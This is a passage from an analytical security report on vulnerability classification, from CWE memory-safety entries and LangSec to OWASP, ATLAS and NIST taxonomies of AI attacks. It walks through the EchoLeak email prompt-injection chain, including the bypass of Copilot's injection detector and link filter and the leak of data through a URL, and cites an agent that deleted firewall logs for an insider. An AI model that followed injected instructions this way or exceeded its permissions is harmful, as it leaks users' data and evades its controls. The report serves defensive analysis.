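| 14 | Stack-based buffer overflow | Overruns a space in the memory for the current task |
| 16 | Heap-based buffer overflow | Overruns a space in the memory it requested while running |

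Several of these names overlap. A program that copies too much input into a stack buffer also writes out of bounds, so a tester could reasonably choose any of three names for the flaw.

C and C++ leave most memory checking to the programmer, while Rust, Java and Kotlin build it into the language. In ordinary Rust code, for example, the compiler rejects a program that would use memory after freeing it, and a running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. A team that switches to Rust deals with most of the seven entries at once, without having to predict which ones it would have produced.

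Earlier efforts had achieved much less. *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) cites Microsoft statistics showing that in 2019, after two decades of heavy investment, about 70% of the security flaws the company fixed were still memory errors. Google's figures had been stuck at what its *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) calls a "stubbornly high plateau".

The number of memory safety vulnerabilities Google found in Android then fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later (The Hacker News, 2025), an average fall of roughly a quarter each year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

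The number of memory flaws in Android fell along with their share of all flaws, so a rise in other flaws can't be the main reason the share fell. The share alone could have misled people. If a system has 50 memory flaws and 50 others, and the others rise to 200, the memory share falls from 50% to 20% even though the number of memory flaws hasn't changed.

Google also compared the density of flaws, or how many there were for a given amount of code. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Vander Stoep said the density of memory flaws in Rust code was about a thousandth of that in Android's C and C++ code. The age of the code or the kinds of component Google chose to write in Rust might explain some of the gap, but neither seems likely to produce a thousandfold difference.

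Google did this mainly by changing how it wrote new code, without first rewriting the old code. Replacing a large C or C++ program can be expensive and take years. Engineers also had to undo changes in Rust only a quarter as often, and those changes spent 25% less time in review. A company might therefore adopt Rust to save time, even if it didn't know about the Top 25.

This is one company's account of one product, and few organisations have Google's resources. But it combines a lower count, share and density with a mechanism that explains all three. This report has no comparable evidence for SQL injection or XSS.

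### One design error under many names

If switching programming languages deals with most of seven named weaknesses, the names may be too narrow. Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, made a similar complaint about flaws in how programs handle input. They treat the inputs a program accepts as a language with a grammar. They argue that the program should check the whole input against that grammar, and reject anything that doesn't fit, before processing it.

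Many programs check some of their input, act on it, and check more later. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), Momot, Bratus and colleagues call this shotgun parsing, because programmers scatter checks through the code and hope that one catches bad input. In slides with the same title, Bratus, Momot and colleagues (2017) object to CWE's entries for SQL injection, XSS and operating system command injection as "Mechanism, not root cause". In their view, each entry describes what happens after a bad design decision to let unchecked input reach code that could act on it.

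Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how the argument works. A computer could send a short message and ask the server to repeat it, stating how long the message was. An attacker sent a few characters but claimed to have sent thousands. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory. In a list of memory errors, this would be classed as an out-of-bounds read. Momot and colleagues would say that the message was invalid, because its stated length didn't match its contents, and that OpenSSL should have discarded it before doing anything else.

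One study estimated that a better design for handling input would have prevented 35 (74.5%) of the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers between January 2015 and June 2016. It attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. The 12 vulnerabilities outside those 35 mostly concerned cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations.

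That is a large share for one cause, but the people who made the estimate were promoting the remedy, and it's easier to see how a design would have prevented a flaw once the flaw is known. OpenSSL also parses many complex messages from untrusted sources, so the share could be lower in other kinds of software.

Some flaws appear even when the input is valid. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) describe a photograph that made some Android phones restart endlessly when it was set as wallpaper. The file was a valid image, so a strict format check would have accepted it, but the phone's colour conversion produced a value that the next step couldn't handle. Ali and colleagues add that LangSec can't prevent errors such as use after free unless invalid input triggers them.

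They also found little sign that developers had adopted LangSec, and knew of no studies on how easy its tools are to use. LangSec may be right about what causes many flaws, but there is no outcome evidence here to compare with Android's.

### The proposed remedy was more names

Momot and colleagues criticised CWE's entries, then asked for a new one for each of seven bad habits, including shotgun parsing, incomplete specifications, and fields that mean different things at different times.

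Suppose two testers have two weeks to examine a program, and they find a tangled piece of code that almost certainly hides a flaw. Proving it could take longer than the whole job. Without proof or a recognised name for the problem, they have only a suspicion, which a manager can ignore. A CWE number gives them a standard reason to report the code, so developers can fix the design before anyone finds the exact attack.

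A case described by Momot and colleagues shows why finding individual flaws isn't enough. Security researchers thoroughly understood a flaw in the Apache web server in 2002, but a very similar one in a rival server, Nginx, took more than ten years to discover. The Nginx code that read incoming messages had 57 branching statements with 272 single-character cases, and Momot and colleagues say that auditors couldn't follow it. Knowing the flaw's name was little help to someone who couldn't read the code, and a name for the unreadable design might have helped more.

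But the same flaw can still be classified in more than one way under the new categories. Momot and colleagues put Heartbleed, one of the best-known flaws in the world, under permissive processing of invalid input, while the slides call it a "shotgun parser" bug. Largely the same people produced both classifications, much as Bishop and Bailey would have predicted. More entries also make CWE harder to learn. It had 956 weaknesses in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and Poll tells students in lecture notes that nobody will know them all.

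### Bugs and features

Poll accepts much of the LangSec diagnosis but thinks it conflates two kinds of flaw that need different fixes. In a processing flaw, a program mishandles its own input, as OpenSSL did. In a forwarding flaw, the program passes input to another system, which then works exactly as designed. For example, a database that runs an injected command has no bug, because it is meant to run commands, but the attacker has gained access to a useful feature.

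Even a perfect parser would not prevent SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website checks every order form against an exact grammar that allows apostrophes because some customers are called O'Brien. A valid form can still contain text that changes the meaning of a badly built database command. The database has to interpret any command it receives, so Poll doubts that programs can completely avoid shotgun parsing when two systems are involved.

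Poll's main advice for forwarding flaws is to stop passing plain text between systems. Plain text doesn't show the receiving system whether the programmer meant it as a name, a web address or a command. Parameterised queries and SafeHtml both supply that information. Poll wanted these remedies added to those Momot and colleagues had listed.

This division separates flaws by the repair they need, which makes it more useful to an engineer than either CWE's many entries or a single root cause. It also fits the history of the three families. SQL injection and XSS have related causes but needed different tools, because a browser accepts text in many more contexts than a database query does. A third remedy, safer languages, reduced the memory errors with the clearest decline, and it doesn't require anyone to define an input's grammar.

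"Memory safety" also works well as a name because everything under it points towards one decision that a company can make, even though it is much broader than "stack-based buffer overflow". "Improper input validation" is broad too, but it gives a team much less idea of what to change.

### Why the counts are hard to read

A higher place on the Top 25 doesn't necessarily mean that a flaw has become more common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the calculation:

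frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

score = frequency × average severity × 100

MITRE rescales severity in the same way before multiplying it by frequency. Suppose the lowest count is 0, the highest is 8,000, and SQL injection has 4,000 records. Its rescaled frequency is 0.5. If every count halved, its rescaled frequency would be 2,000 / 4,000, which is still 0.5. The Top 25 can therefore show which weaknesses are more common or severe than others, but not whether software is getting safer overall.

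The raw counts have a different problem, which is that they can rise just because more records are labelled. MITRE's 2025 data included 39,080 vulnerability records, and the organisations that published them had supplied a CWE label for 67%, up from 53% the year before. If nobody else had labelled the rest, this change alone would have raised the count for a typical weakness by about a quarter. Others do label some of them, so the real effect is hard to calculate.

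Labelling habits also differ. One organisation, with 1,884 of the records MITRE reviewed, often gave a flaw both a specific label and the broader one above it. This affected the results so much that MITRE removed the broader labels. MITRE also ended its earlier practice of converting specific labels into a simplified set of 130. Under the new method, Improper Privilege Management had 219 records and dropped off the list. It would have had 633 if MITRE had included the narrower weaknesses beneath it, and MITRE thinks the old method would probably have kept it on the list.

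Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) shows how far reports of a flaw can differ from attacks that use it. The number of records labelled CSRF rose from 1,301 to 1,750 in a year, and CSRF reached third place. Yet none of the 2025 CSRF records was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

| Weakness | Place in 2019 | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 | Known to be exploited (2025 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
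| Cross-site scripting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use after free | 7 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Operating system command injection | Below 9 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The seven memory entries have 39 known exploited cases in total, counting a case twice if it has two labels. XSS and SQL injection have 11. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, suggests that XSS may get too much attention because of its high count. Companies deciding what to fix first should probably give more weight to the last column, although it misses attacks that nobody has noticed.

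### What a list may have contributed

Jarzombek noticed that five weaknesses from the 2009 list, including SQL injection and XSS, were still on it in 2025, and asked at what point it becomes negligent to ship software with weaknesses that have been publicized for 16 years.

The same problem appears in CISA's review of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws involve "stubborn" weaknesses, which have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin gives the same percentage for weaknesses that people called "unforgivable" almost two decades ago. These are different groups, so one description is probably wrong. Either way, attackers are making heavy use of weaknesses that the industry named long ago.

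CISA blames organisational culture more than a lack of technical knowledge. Sachin Kode, who works for a security vendor, told Lagonsin that the industry has "an incentive and execution gap". If they are right, another list of the same flaws won't teach companies much.

Even so, there might have been more SQL injection without the lists. They also give people who want a fix something to show whoever controls the budget. CISA and the FBI cited SQL injection's place on the 2023 Top 25 when they appealed to executives. The agencies also asked manufacturers to label their flaws accurately so that customers could see which types kept coming back. Google had to count memory flaws as a group to show that Rust was working.

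None of these figures isolates the effect of a list. Android had safer languages, Google's money and years of publicity about memory errors at the same time. SQL injection was also publicized and had a remedy, but each company decided for itself whether to use it.

Researchers could test this effect by comparing weaknesses on either side of MITRE's Top 25 cut-off. MITRE separately lists the weaknesses ranked 26 to 40, which are nearly as common and severe as those at the bottom of the Top 25 but get much less publicity. If a place in the Top 25 makes programmers more careful, weaknesses just above the cut-off should decline faster in later years than those just below it. Researchers would have to measure this by testing similar programs in the same way each year. CVE counts could suggest the opposite trend, because more people look for a weakness once it makes the list.

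Even a positive result would only apply to flaws that, unlike prompt injection, programmers already know how to prevent reliably.

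## Do the AI lists agree with one another?

The AI lists largely agree on which attacks exist, but their publishers sort them differently. One list may classify an incident by how the attacker got in and another by what the attacker stole, so several labels for the same incident can all be correct. Some labels do conflict. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, has had two weakness codes, and neither is the code for prompt injection. Researchers have done little to test whether different people would give the same AI incident the same label, and the agreement figures that exist vary enormously between categories.

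### What each scheme sorts

MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker does, using tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). It borrows this structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, *Securing AI Systems*, 2025). ATLAS also links techniques to attacks on real systems, which helps people who investigate break-ins.

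NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning divides attacks first by the type of AI system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective, such as stealing private data or making the system unavailable. One method can serve several objectives, so the same attack can appear in several places. Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute and its host agency, found model poisoning listed under three separate numbers. They also say that two of NIST's entries, Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs, describe identical attacks. They sort their own eleven attack types by technical method to avoid such overlaps.

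Cisco's scheme, by Chang and colleagues, also starts with the attacker's objective, then lists techniques for reaching it. For example, Goal Hijacking is an objective, and Direct Prompt Injection is one of four main techniques for it. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that techniques often support several. A separate part of the scheme lists 25 categories of harmful content, which most security lists leave out.

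The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, sorts threats by where in the system they arise. Its MAESTRO framework has seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. Microsoft's list of agent failure modes separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new to agents from ones that earlier AI systems had.

OWASP's LLM and agent lists follow no single organizing principle. OWASP also has lists for two agent components: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

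| Scheme | Main division |
|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM Top 10 and Agentic Top 10 | Mixed: ways in, missing controls and harms |
| OWASP's lists for MCP and agent skills | One component per list |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's goal, then the technique |
| NIST's taxonomy | Type of AI system, then the attacker's objective |
| Cisco's framework | The attacker's objective, then the technique; harmful content separately |
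| MAESTRO | System layer |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Security or safety; new to agents or not |
| CWE | Type of weakness |

Similar names can therefore refer to different things. Cisco's Goal Hijacking is the purpose of an attack, while OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack is mostly the way an attack begins. If an attacker redirects the sales assistant to steal a price list, the attack fits OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack, but in Cisco's scheme the theft could equally belong under an objective about data.

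OWASP's own lists differ about which threats deserve an entry. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by the two leaders of the LLM list, describes a field of 20 candidates for the 2026 edition. Practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth and the exploitation of MCP tools seventh, but OWASP left both out of the published ten. Memory poisoning does have an entry in the Agentic Top 10. This may be a sensible division of labour, since both threats mainly concern agents, but a company that reads only the LLM list will miss a threat that OWASP's own voters put near the top. (There were only about 29 of these voters, far fewer than the "hundreds of practitioners" in OWASP's accounts of the list would suggest.)

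### One email, several labels

EchoLeak is a good test case because it has a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, and several organisations have classified it. In general terms, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with company data.
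3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes private data into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer loads the address, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

The attack doesn't require the employee to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes it as a chain of bypasses, including ones that got past Microsoft's detector for injected prompts and its link filter. Willison treats the attack as another case of his "lethal trifecta".

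The table shows how the incident fits four schemes. Some labels come from an official record and others follow from the entries' definitions.

| Scheme | Label | What the label describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 | Prompt Injection | The way in | Definition |
| LLM Top 10 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The harm | Definition |
| LLM Top 10 | Improper Output Handling | The unchecked web address | Definition |
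| Agentic Top 10 | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | The change of task | OWASP's own example |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | The attacker's method | Definition |
| ATLAS | LLM Data Leakage | How the data got out | Definition |
| CWE | CWE-77, Command Injection | The weakness | CVE record until February 2026 |
| CWE | CWE-74, Injection | The weakness, more broadly | CVE record since February 2026 |

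Most of these labels describe different parts of the same attack. The attacker used prompt injection to get in, the hijacked assistant did the wrong task, and the company lost private data. Even Microsoft's short entry in the CVE record uses two labels. In the copy kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the title is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", while the summary begins with "Ai command injection". Anyone sorting incidents by title rather than summary would count this one as a leak instead of an injection, so prompt injection could end up under other names in incident data.

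OWASP's incident tracker adds the codes for tool misuse and memory poisoning, although this email was in an ordinary mailbox, not in the agent's stored memory.

The CWE codes conflict more seriously, because both are supposed to identify the same underlying weakness. CWE arranges injection flaws in a tree, with CWE-74 covering injection of every kind. CWE-77, command injection, sits beneath it, and CWE-1427 sits beneath CWE-77. MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines that weakness as building a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's directions. MITRE added CWE-1427 in November 2024, almost seven months before Microsoft published EchoLeak.

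A change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unofficial copy of the record, shows that EchoLeak's label changed from CWE-77 to CWE-74 on 20 February 2026, which put it one step further from the entry made for prompt injection. The older label still appears elsewhere, for example in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Microsoft may have had a good reason to avoid CWE-1427. MITRE warns that a different weakness might be the root cause when a prompt includes third-party material that the developer shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak fits that description, but MITRE doesn't name the other weakness in its note.

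Other organisations have made the opposite choice. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 vulnerabilities under the code, the latest from mid-October 2026. One is in MoviePilot, a program whose agent could read malicious instructions on a web page and run commands on the user's computer. VulnCheck, the company that filed the record, chose CWE-1427 even though the instructions came from a third party. A search for prompt injection's own code will therefore return MoviePilot but not EchoLeak.

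The organisations also disagree about how severe EchoLeak was. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). According to GCVE, the scores differ because Microsoft and the NVD made different judgements about whether the damage could reach beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it.

### Several attributes instead of one class

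If labels differ because each describes part of an incident, a classifier could record the parts separately. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, propose this after reviewing 66 studies. They write a threat as

*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

where *S* is the part of the agent that the attack affects, *B* is the boundary it crosses, *P* is the security property it violates, and *A* is the kind of agent in which researchers have tested it. Each attribute can have more than one value. For EchoLeak, a reasonable entry would be:

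- **Affected part:** the model's prompt and reasoning
- **Boundary:** between outside content and the agent
- **Security property:** confidentiality
- **Architecture:** a single agent

Nobody then has to choose between "prompt injection", which the boundary covers, and "information disclosure", which the security property covers. A company worried about leaks can find every threat to confidentiality, wherever it starts, and an engineer responsible for email can find every threat that enters with outside content.

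The scheme also separates known threats from tested ones. Among 22 studies with public code, data or other materials, Baek and colleagues found that most evidence concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually with one agent. Attacks that persist, spread through complex groups of agents or exploit the people using them had been tested less, a difference that a flat list doesn't show.

But the four attributes don't record the order of events. An email that corrupts an agent's memory and later causes a leak could have the same entry as a leak that later corrupts the memory, although a defender would want to interrupt them at different points. The kill chain of Brodt and colleagues is better for showing that order. The attributes also differ from Bishop's conditions, because an engineer can stop an attack by removing one of his conditions but can't remove "confidentiality".

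The fourth attribute also differs from the others because it describes the research. If someone demonstrates a known attack on a group of agents next month, the attack's entry will change even though the attack is the same.

More attributes also create more chances to disagree. Suppose two people agree on each attribute 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on all four is

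0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

It would still be an improvement if people who classified a threat differently could see that they agreed on the boundary and differed only on the affected part. With a single class, they would know only that their answers differed. Baek and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders in their method section, so it is too early to know whether people can apply the scheme consistently.

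### Why a coverage score doesn't measure agreement

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, the March 2026 study in which OWASP's agent work scored 65.3% for coverage, is the broadest comparison of these schemes. A team from Crew Scaler, a small organisation, wrote it in response to a request for information from NIST.

The team first described how agent systems work, in 86 chapters. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of the description, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these for accuracy and relevance. The final set has 193 main threats in nine categories, and each framework received a score on a three-point scale for each threat. The method section leaves out who scored the frameworks and whether a second person checked the scores.

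The way the threats were selected put some frameworks at a disadvantage. The team's prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, partly to avoid repeating NIST's publications. A framework that focuses on single models, as much of NIST's taxonomy does, could therefore score badly because the test left out most of what it covers.

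Some of the 193 threats are also near duplicates. One describes tools that run invisibly behind several kinds of interface, including suggestions that appear while a person is typing, and another describes tools that run invisibly behind such suggestions. A framework that addresses this problem can score for it twice.

The abstract is hard to interpret too. It gives OWASP 65.3% overall, but says that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category. These can't both be true if they use the same measure, because an average of 65.3% requires at least one category to score that high or higher. Perhaps the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum of 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just below the team's minimum acceptable score of 2. If the lowest possible score is 1, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33% on this measure.

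Better scoring wouldn't turn coverage into agreement. One framework could cover 97 of the threats and another the remaining 96. Both would score about 50% without having a single threat in common. For two frameworks that cover the sets of threats *X* and *Y*, a more useful number would be

overlap = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

which is 0 in this example and 1 when both cover exactly the same threats. The study's scores for individual threats should be enough to calculate this for every pair of frameworks. Even complete overlap would only show that two frameworks discuss the same threats, and their users might still file a real incident in different places.

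### Do people give the same incident the same label?

The largest set of labelled AI incidents is the one behind OWASP's 2026 LLM list. Three language models sorted the incidents and could put each one under any of 20 candidate entries or mark it as out of scope. The list's leaders then used human checks to estimate each entry's precision, the share of incidents filed there that belonged there. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, precision was 93% for both Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, 31% for Hidden Context Exposure, and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

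The low figures are understandable. Attackers often expose a model's hidden instructions to help them write a better injection, so one incident involves both entries. The models also confused attacks on databases of embeddings with data poisoning, which is closely related. Other cases might have no single right answer, even for a careful person. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a weaponised use of AI, and possibly a way around filters designed for text. All three were separate candidate entries, and the paper attributes the overlap to the categories themselves.

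These figures compare models with a human answer key and don't show how often people agree with one another. The reviewer who labelled 1,200 incidents for the key made a first judgement without help, then saw the models' votes before making the final decision. The unaided first judgement limits the models' influence on the key but doesn't remove it. The paper also gives a kappa of 0.20, which measures agreement between the practitioners' ranking of the threats and the ranking from the incidents, not agreement on labels. Its 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

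In a smaller check on 46 incidents that OWASP's agent group had collected separately, the classification reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. The figure may be low partly because an incident can have several labels. If the 46 incidents averaged 3.6 labels each, like the seven in OWASP's tracker, and the classifier chose one for each incident, it could have reproduced at most 1 / 3.6, or about 28%, of the assignments even with no mistakes.

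The best evidence of agreement between people is still the 79% match between the two coders in *Agents of Chaos*. OWASP could run a similar test on its agent list, using the design in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers classify the same incidents independently, then discuss their differences and agree on a label. MIT uses these labels to evaluate eight language models.

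Ordinary software flaws should be easier to label, because the labeller can often read the faulty code and the repair. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, tested this on 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software. They built a tool that uses language models to read the description, advisory, code and fix, and choose a weakness label. A different language model judged every case where the tool disagreed with the NVD.

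| Result | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The tool and the NVD chose the same label | 49.7% |
| They differed, and the NVD was right | 15.3% |
| They differed, and both labels were reasonable | 31.4% |
| They differed, and the NVD's label contradicted the evidence | 3.6% |

The paper's emphasis on exact matches, which covered only about half the labels, makes the NVD look worse than it is. Adding the second row shows that the NVD's label was right in 65% of cases. People checked the 564 cases in the last row and confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the total. The larger problem is that CWE allows two reasonable answers in 31.4% of cases, so two labellers could disagree on nearly a third of vulnerabilities without either being wrong.

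Agreement again depended heavily on the category. The tool matched 89% of the NVD's labels for cross-site scripting but only 22% for use after free, where several broader or narrower labels can also apply. It never matched Improper Access Control, because it could choose only from entries that MITRE allows for labelling, and MITRE discourages that one as too broad. OWASP's precision figures measure something different, but they also suggest that people and models label consistently when a category has clear boundaries.

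One of six common patterns among the confirmed errors was confusing a cause with its consequence. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption method should use only once, which let attackers recover a secret key. The NVD labelled the flaw as an exposure of sensitive information. Like EchoLeak's title, that label describes what the attacker gained, so someone studying the encryption mistake would miss the case.

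Nong and colleagues also found that the organisation assigning the label predicted its quality better than the year, the programming language or the severity did. EchoLeak and MoviePilot fit this pattern, since their codes seem to differ more because Microsoft and VulnCheck label differently than because the attacks differ. AI incidents will probably be harder to label consistently than open-source flaws, because many reports are news stories or short advisories with no code to inspect.

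### What a crosswalk keeps and loses

OWASP has responded to the number of schemes mainly with crosswalks, tables that map the entries of one list to those of another. The 2026 LLM list includes a crosswalk to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's own Agentic Top 10, among others (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* counts nine "external" frameworks, while Cyber Security News names eight, two of which are OWASP's own. OWASP's separate, larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including international standards and the EU's AI Act.

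Such a table lets a bank that already reports to its auditors under a NIST framework look up prompt injection and see which of its existing controls are relevant, without adopting a new scheme or building the mapping itself. An investigator who starts from an OWASP entry can find the corresponding ATLAS techniques and read about earlier attacks.

But a match in a crosswalk doesn't have to mean that two entries are the same. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own prompt injection class to four entries in ATLAS and six in NIST's taxonomy:

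| ATLAS entries | NIST entries |
|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection |
| LLM Jailbreak | Prompt Injection |
| Extract LLM System Prompt | Misaligned Outputs |
| RAG Poisoning | Prompt Extraction |
| | Leaking Information from User Interactions |
| | Compromising Connected Resources |

Each match is reasonable by itself. But suppose a company has ATLAS labels on its incidents and converts them to NIST labels through the prompt injection class. This links every entry on the left to every entry on the right, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. One pair joins RAG Poisoning, which means planting text in documents that an application retrieves, to Prompt Extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its instructions. These are different attacks, but the conversion loses the distinction between them, and converting the labels back won't recover it.

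The missing information is whether two entries are equivalent, one includes the other, or they only overlap. Mann and Christey drew this distinction for CVE, and the Secure Controls Framework records it in its mapping of the web Top Ten, using a method based on set theory. With a column showing the type of relationship, the company in the example would know that the entries in each pair only overlap, and that someone has to reread the incident before changing its label.

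Crosswalks also depend on who writes them. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, mapped eight types of attack on agents to the LLM Top 10, ATLAS and Cisco's scheme. No type has a match in all three. The table matches resource exhaustion only to Cisco's scheme, although OWASP's LLM Top 10 covers the same problem under Unbounded Consumption. Kodathala says the table isn't meant to be complete, but a reader could easily conclude from a blank that a list had missed a threat.

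Finally, a crosswalk has to be updated when the lists change. Cyber Security News's table of the 2026 edition still lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, its 2025 number, although LLM10 is now Improper Output Handling. Anyone who finds "LLM10" without a year in an old spreadsheet has to know which edition it refers to before looking up the match.

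## What do the lists change once organisations adopt them?

Technology companies, governments and insurers use OWASP's AI lists, mostly to sort products, plan tests and describe losses. The lists have also influenced some of what people build. One new guardrail, a program that screens an agent's messages for signs of attack, took its categories from them. But nobody seems to have measured whether organisations that use the lists suffer fewer attacks or lose less when attacks succeed.

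### Products sorted by entry

Microsoft mapped features of Copilot Studio to the Agentic Top 10 and then, in April, released the free Agent Governance Toolkit, which it describes as the first toolkit to address all ten agentic risks (Microsoft, 2026). In the toolkit's announcement, Microsoft also calls OWASP's list a "formal taxonomy", although the list doesn't meet the definition of one.

When a vendor claims that its product addresses all ten entries, a buyer learns little about how much of each entry it covers. ASI03, for example, includes stolen tokens, inherited permissions and instructions relayed between agents. A vendor whose product deals with only one of these could still claim to address ASI03.

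The existence of two lists gives vendors another sales argument. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) says that the LLM list secures the model, the agentic list secures what the agent does, and readers need both. A10 Networks, which sells AI guardrails, published the post. The advice may still be sound, since the two lists leave out different things.

OWASP also runs a directory of security products, which buyers can sort by list entry. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* contains 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones, and OWASP says that it doesn't endorse them. A product can appear under several stages of a system's life:

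| Stage | Products |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 110 |
| Monitoring | 93 |
| Operation | 85 |
| Deployment | 59 |
| Development and experiments | 55 |
| Scoping and planning | 45 |

Deciding what a sales assistant may read and whom it may write to is planning work. About one in six products in the directory claims to help with planning, compared with two in five for testing. Someone who starts from an entry on the list and looks for a remedy in the directory will therefore find many more products for testing and monitoring agents than for designing safer ones. This doesn't prove that companies neglect planning, because a company can remove a permission without buying anything.

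OWASP makes a larger claim about its influence. In a March press release, OWASP (2026) named five former sponsors that bigger security companies had bought, including Lakera, now part of Check Point, and Prompt Security, now part of SentinelOne. It said these deals underscored the "foundational role" of its frameworks in shaping the market. The deals show that large companies wanted AI security products, but not that the lists were the reason, and companies that sponsor an AI security project were already in that market. Better evidence would be several vendors adding a feature they had not planned soon after OWASP published an entry.

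### What governments took from the lists

The most prominent official advice on agents recommends OWASP's work without adopting its categories. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They tell organisations to model threats with up-to-date risk taxonomies, and give OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS as examples. Their own account of the risks has five groups:

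- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** a permission check runs once at start-up and is out of date by the time the agent acts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** errors and attacks spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which component caused an action.

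These groups overlap too. The agencies illustrate behaviour risk with an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access and doesn't check whether the insider belongs to the IT group. This is also a confused deputy problem, which the agencies discuss under privilege.

The agencies also warn that existing frameworks may miss attacks that only affect agents. They name the 2025 LLM Top 10 and ATLAS as frameworks that focus on language models. They don't assess the Agentic Top 10, which was then five months old and appears only in their reading list.

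Two other recommendations bear more directly on fragmentation. The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing security work, not as a separate discipline. They also say that analysing components one at a time is not enough, because many risks come from how components interact. They therefore recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them.

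For the sales assistant, the analysts might start with "a competitor gets our price list" and ask which actions could cause it. The mail tool could send the list to an unknown address, the saleswoman could approve a misleading request, or another agent could pass the file on. They would find the missing limit on recipients without deciding whether the problem was goal hijack, tool misuse or identity abuse. This analysis takes more time and skill than reading a list of ten, which is probably why the agencies recommend both.

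Formal standards have incorporated less of the lists. The agencies call the relevant standards immature. Their reading list includes both the Agentic Top 10 and a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI, but they don't map one to the other. The crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* makes the lists easier to use alongside a standard, but it doesn't mean a standards body has adopted them.

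European law also focuses on vulnerabilities in products rather than named threats. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Act governs products, not how customers deploy agents. If a company gives a sound product far too much access, the company has the problem OWASP calls Excessive Agency, but the manufacturer may have no vulnerability to report.

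### A guardrail built from the lists

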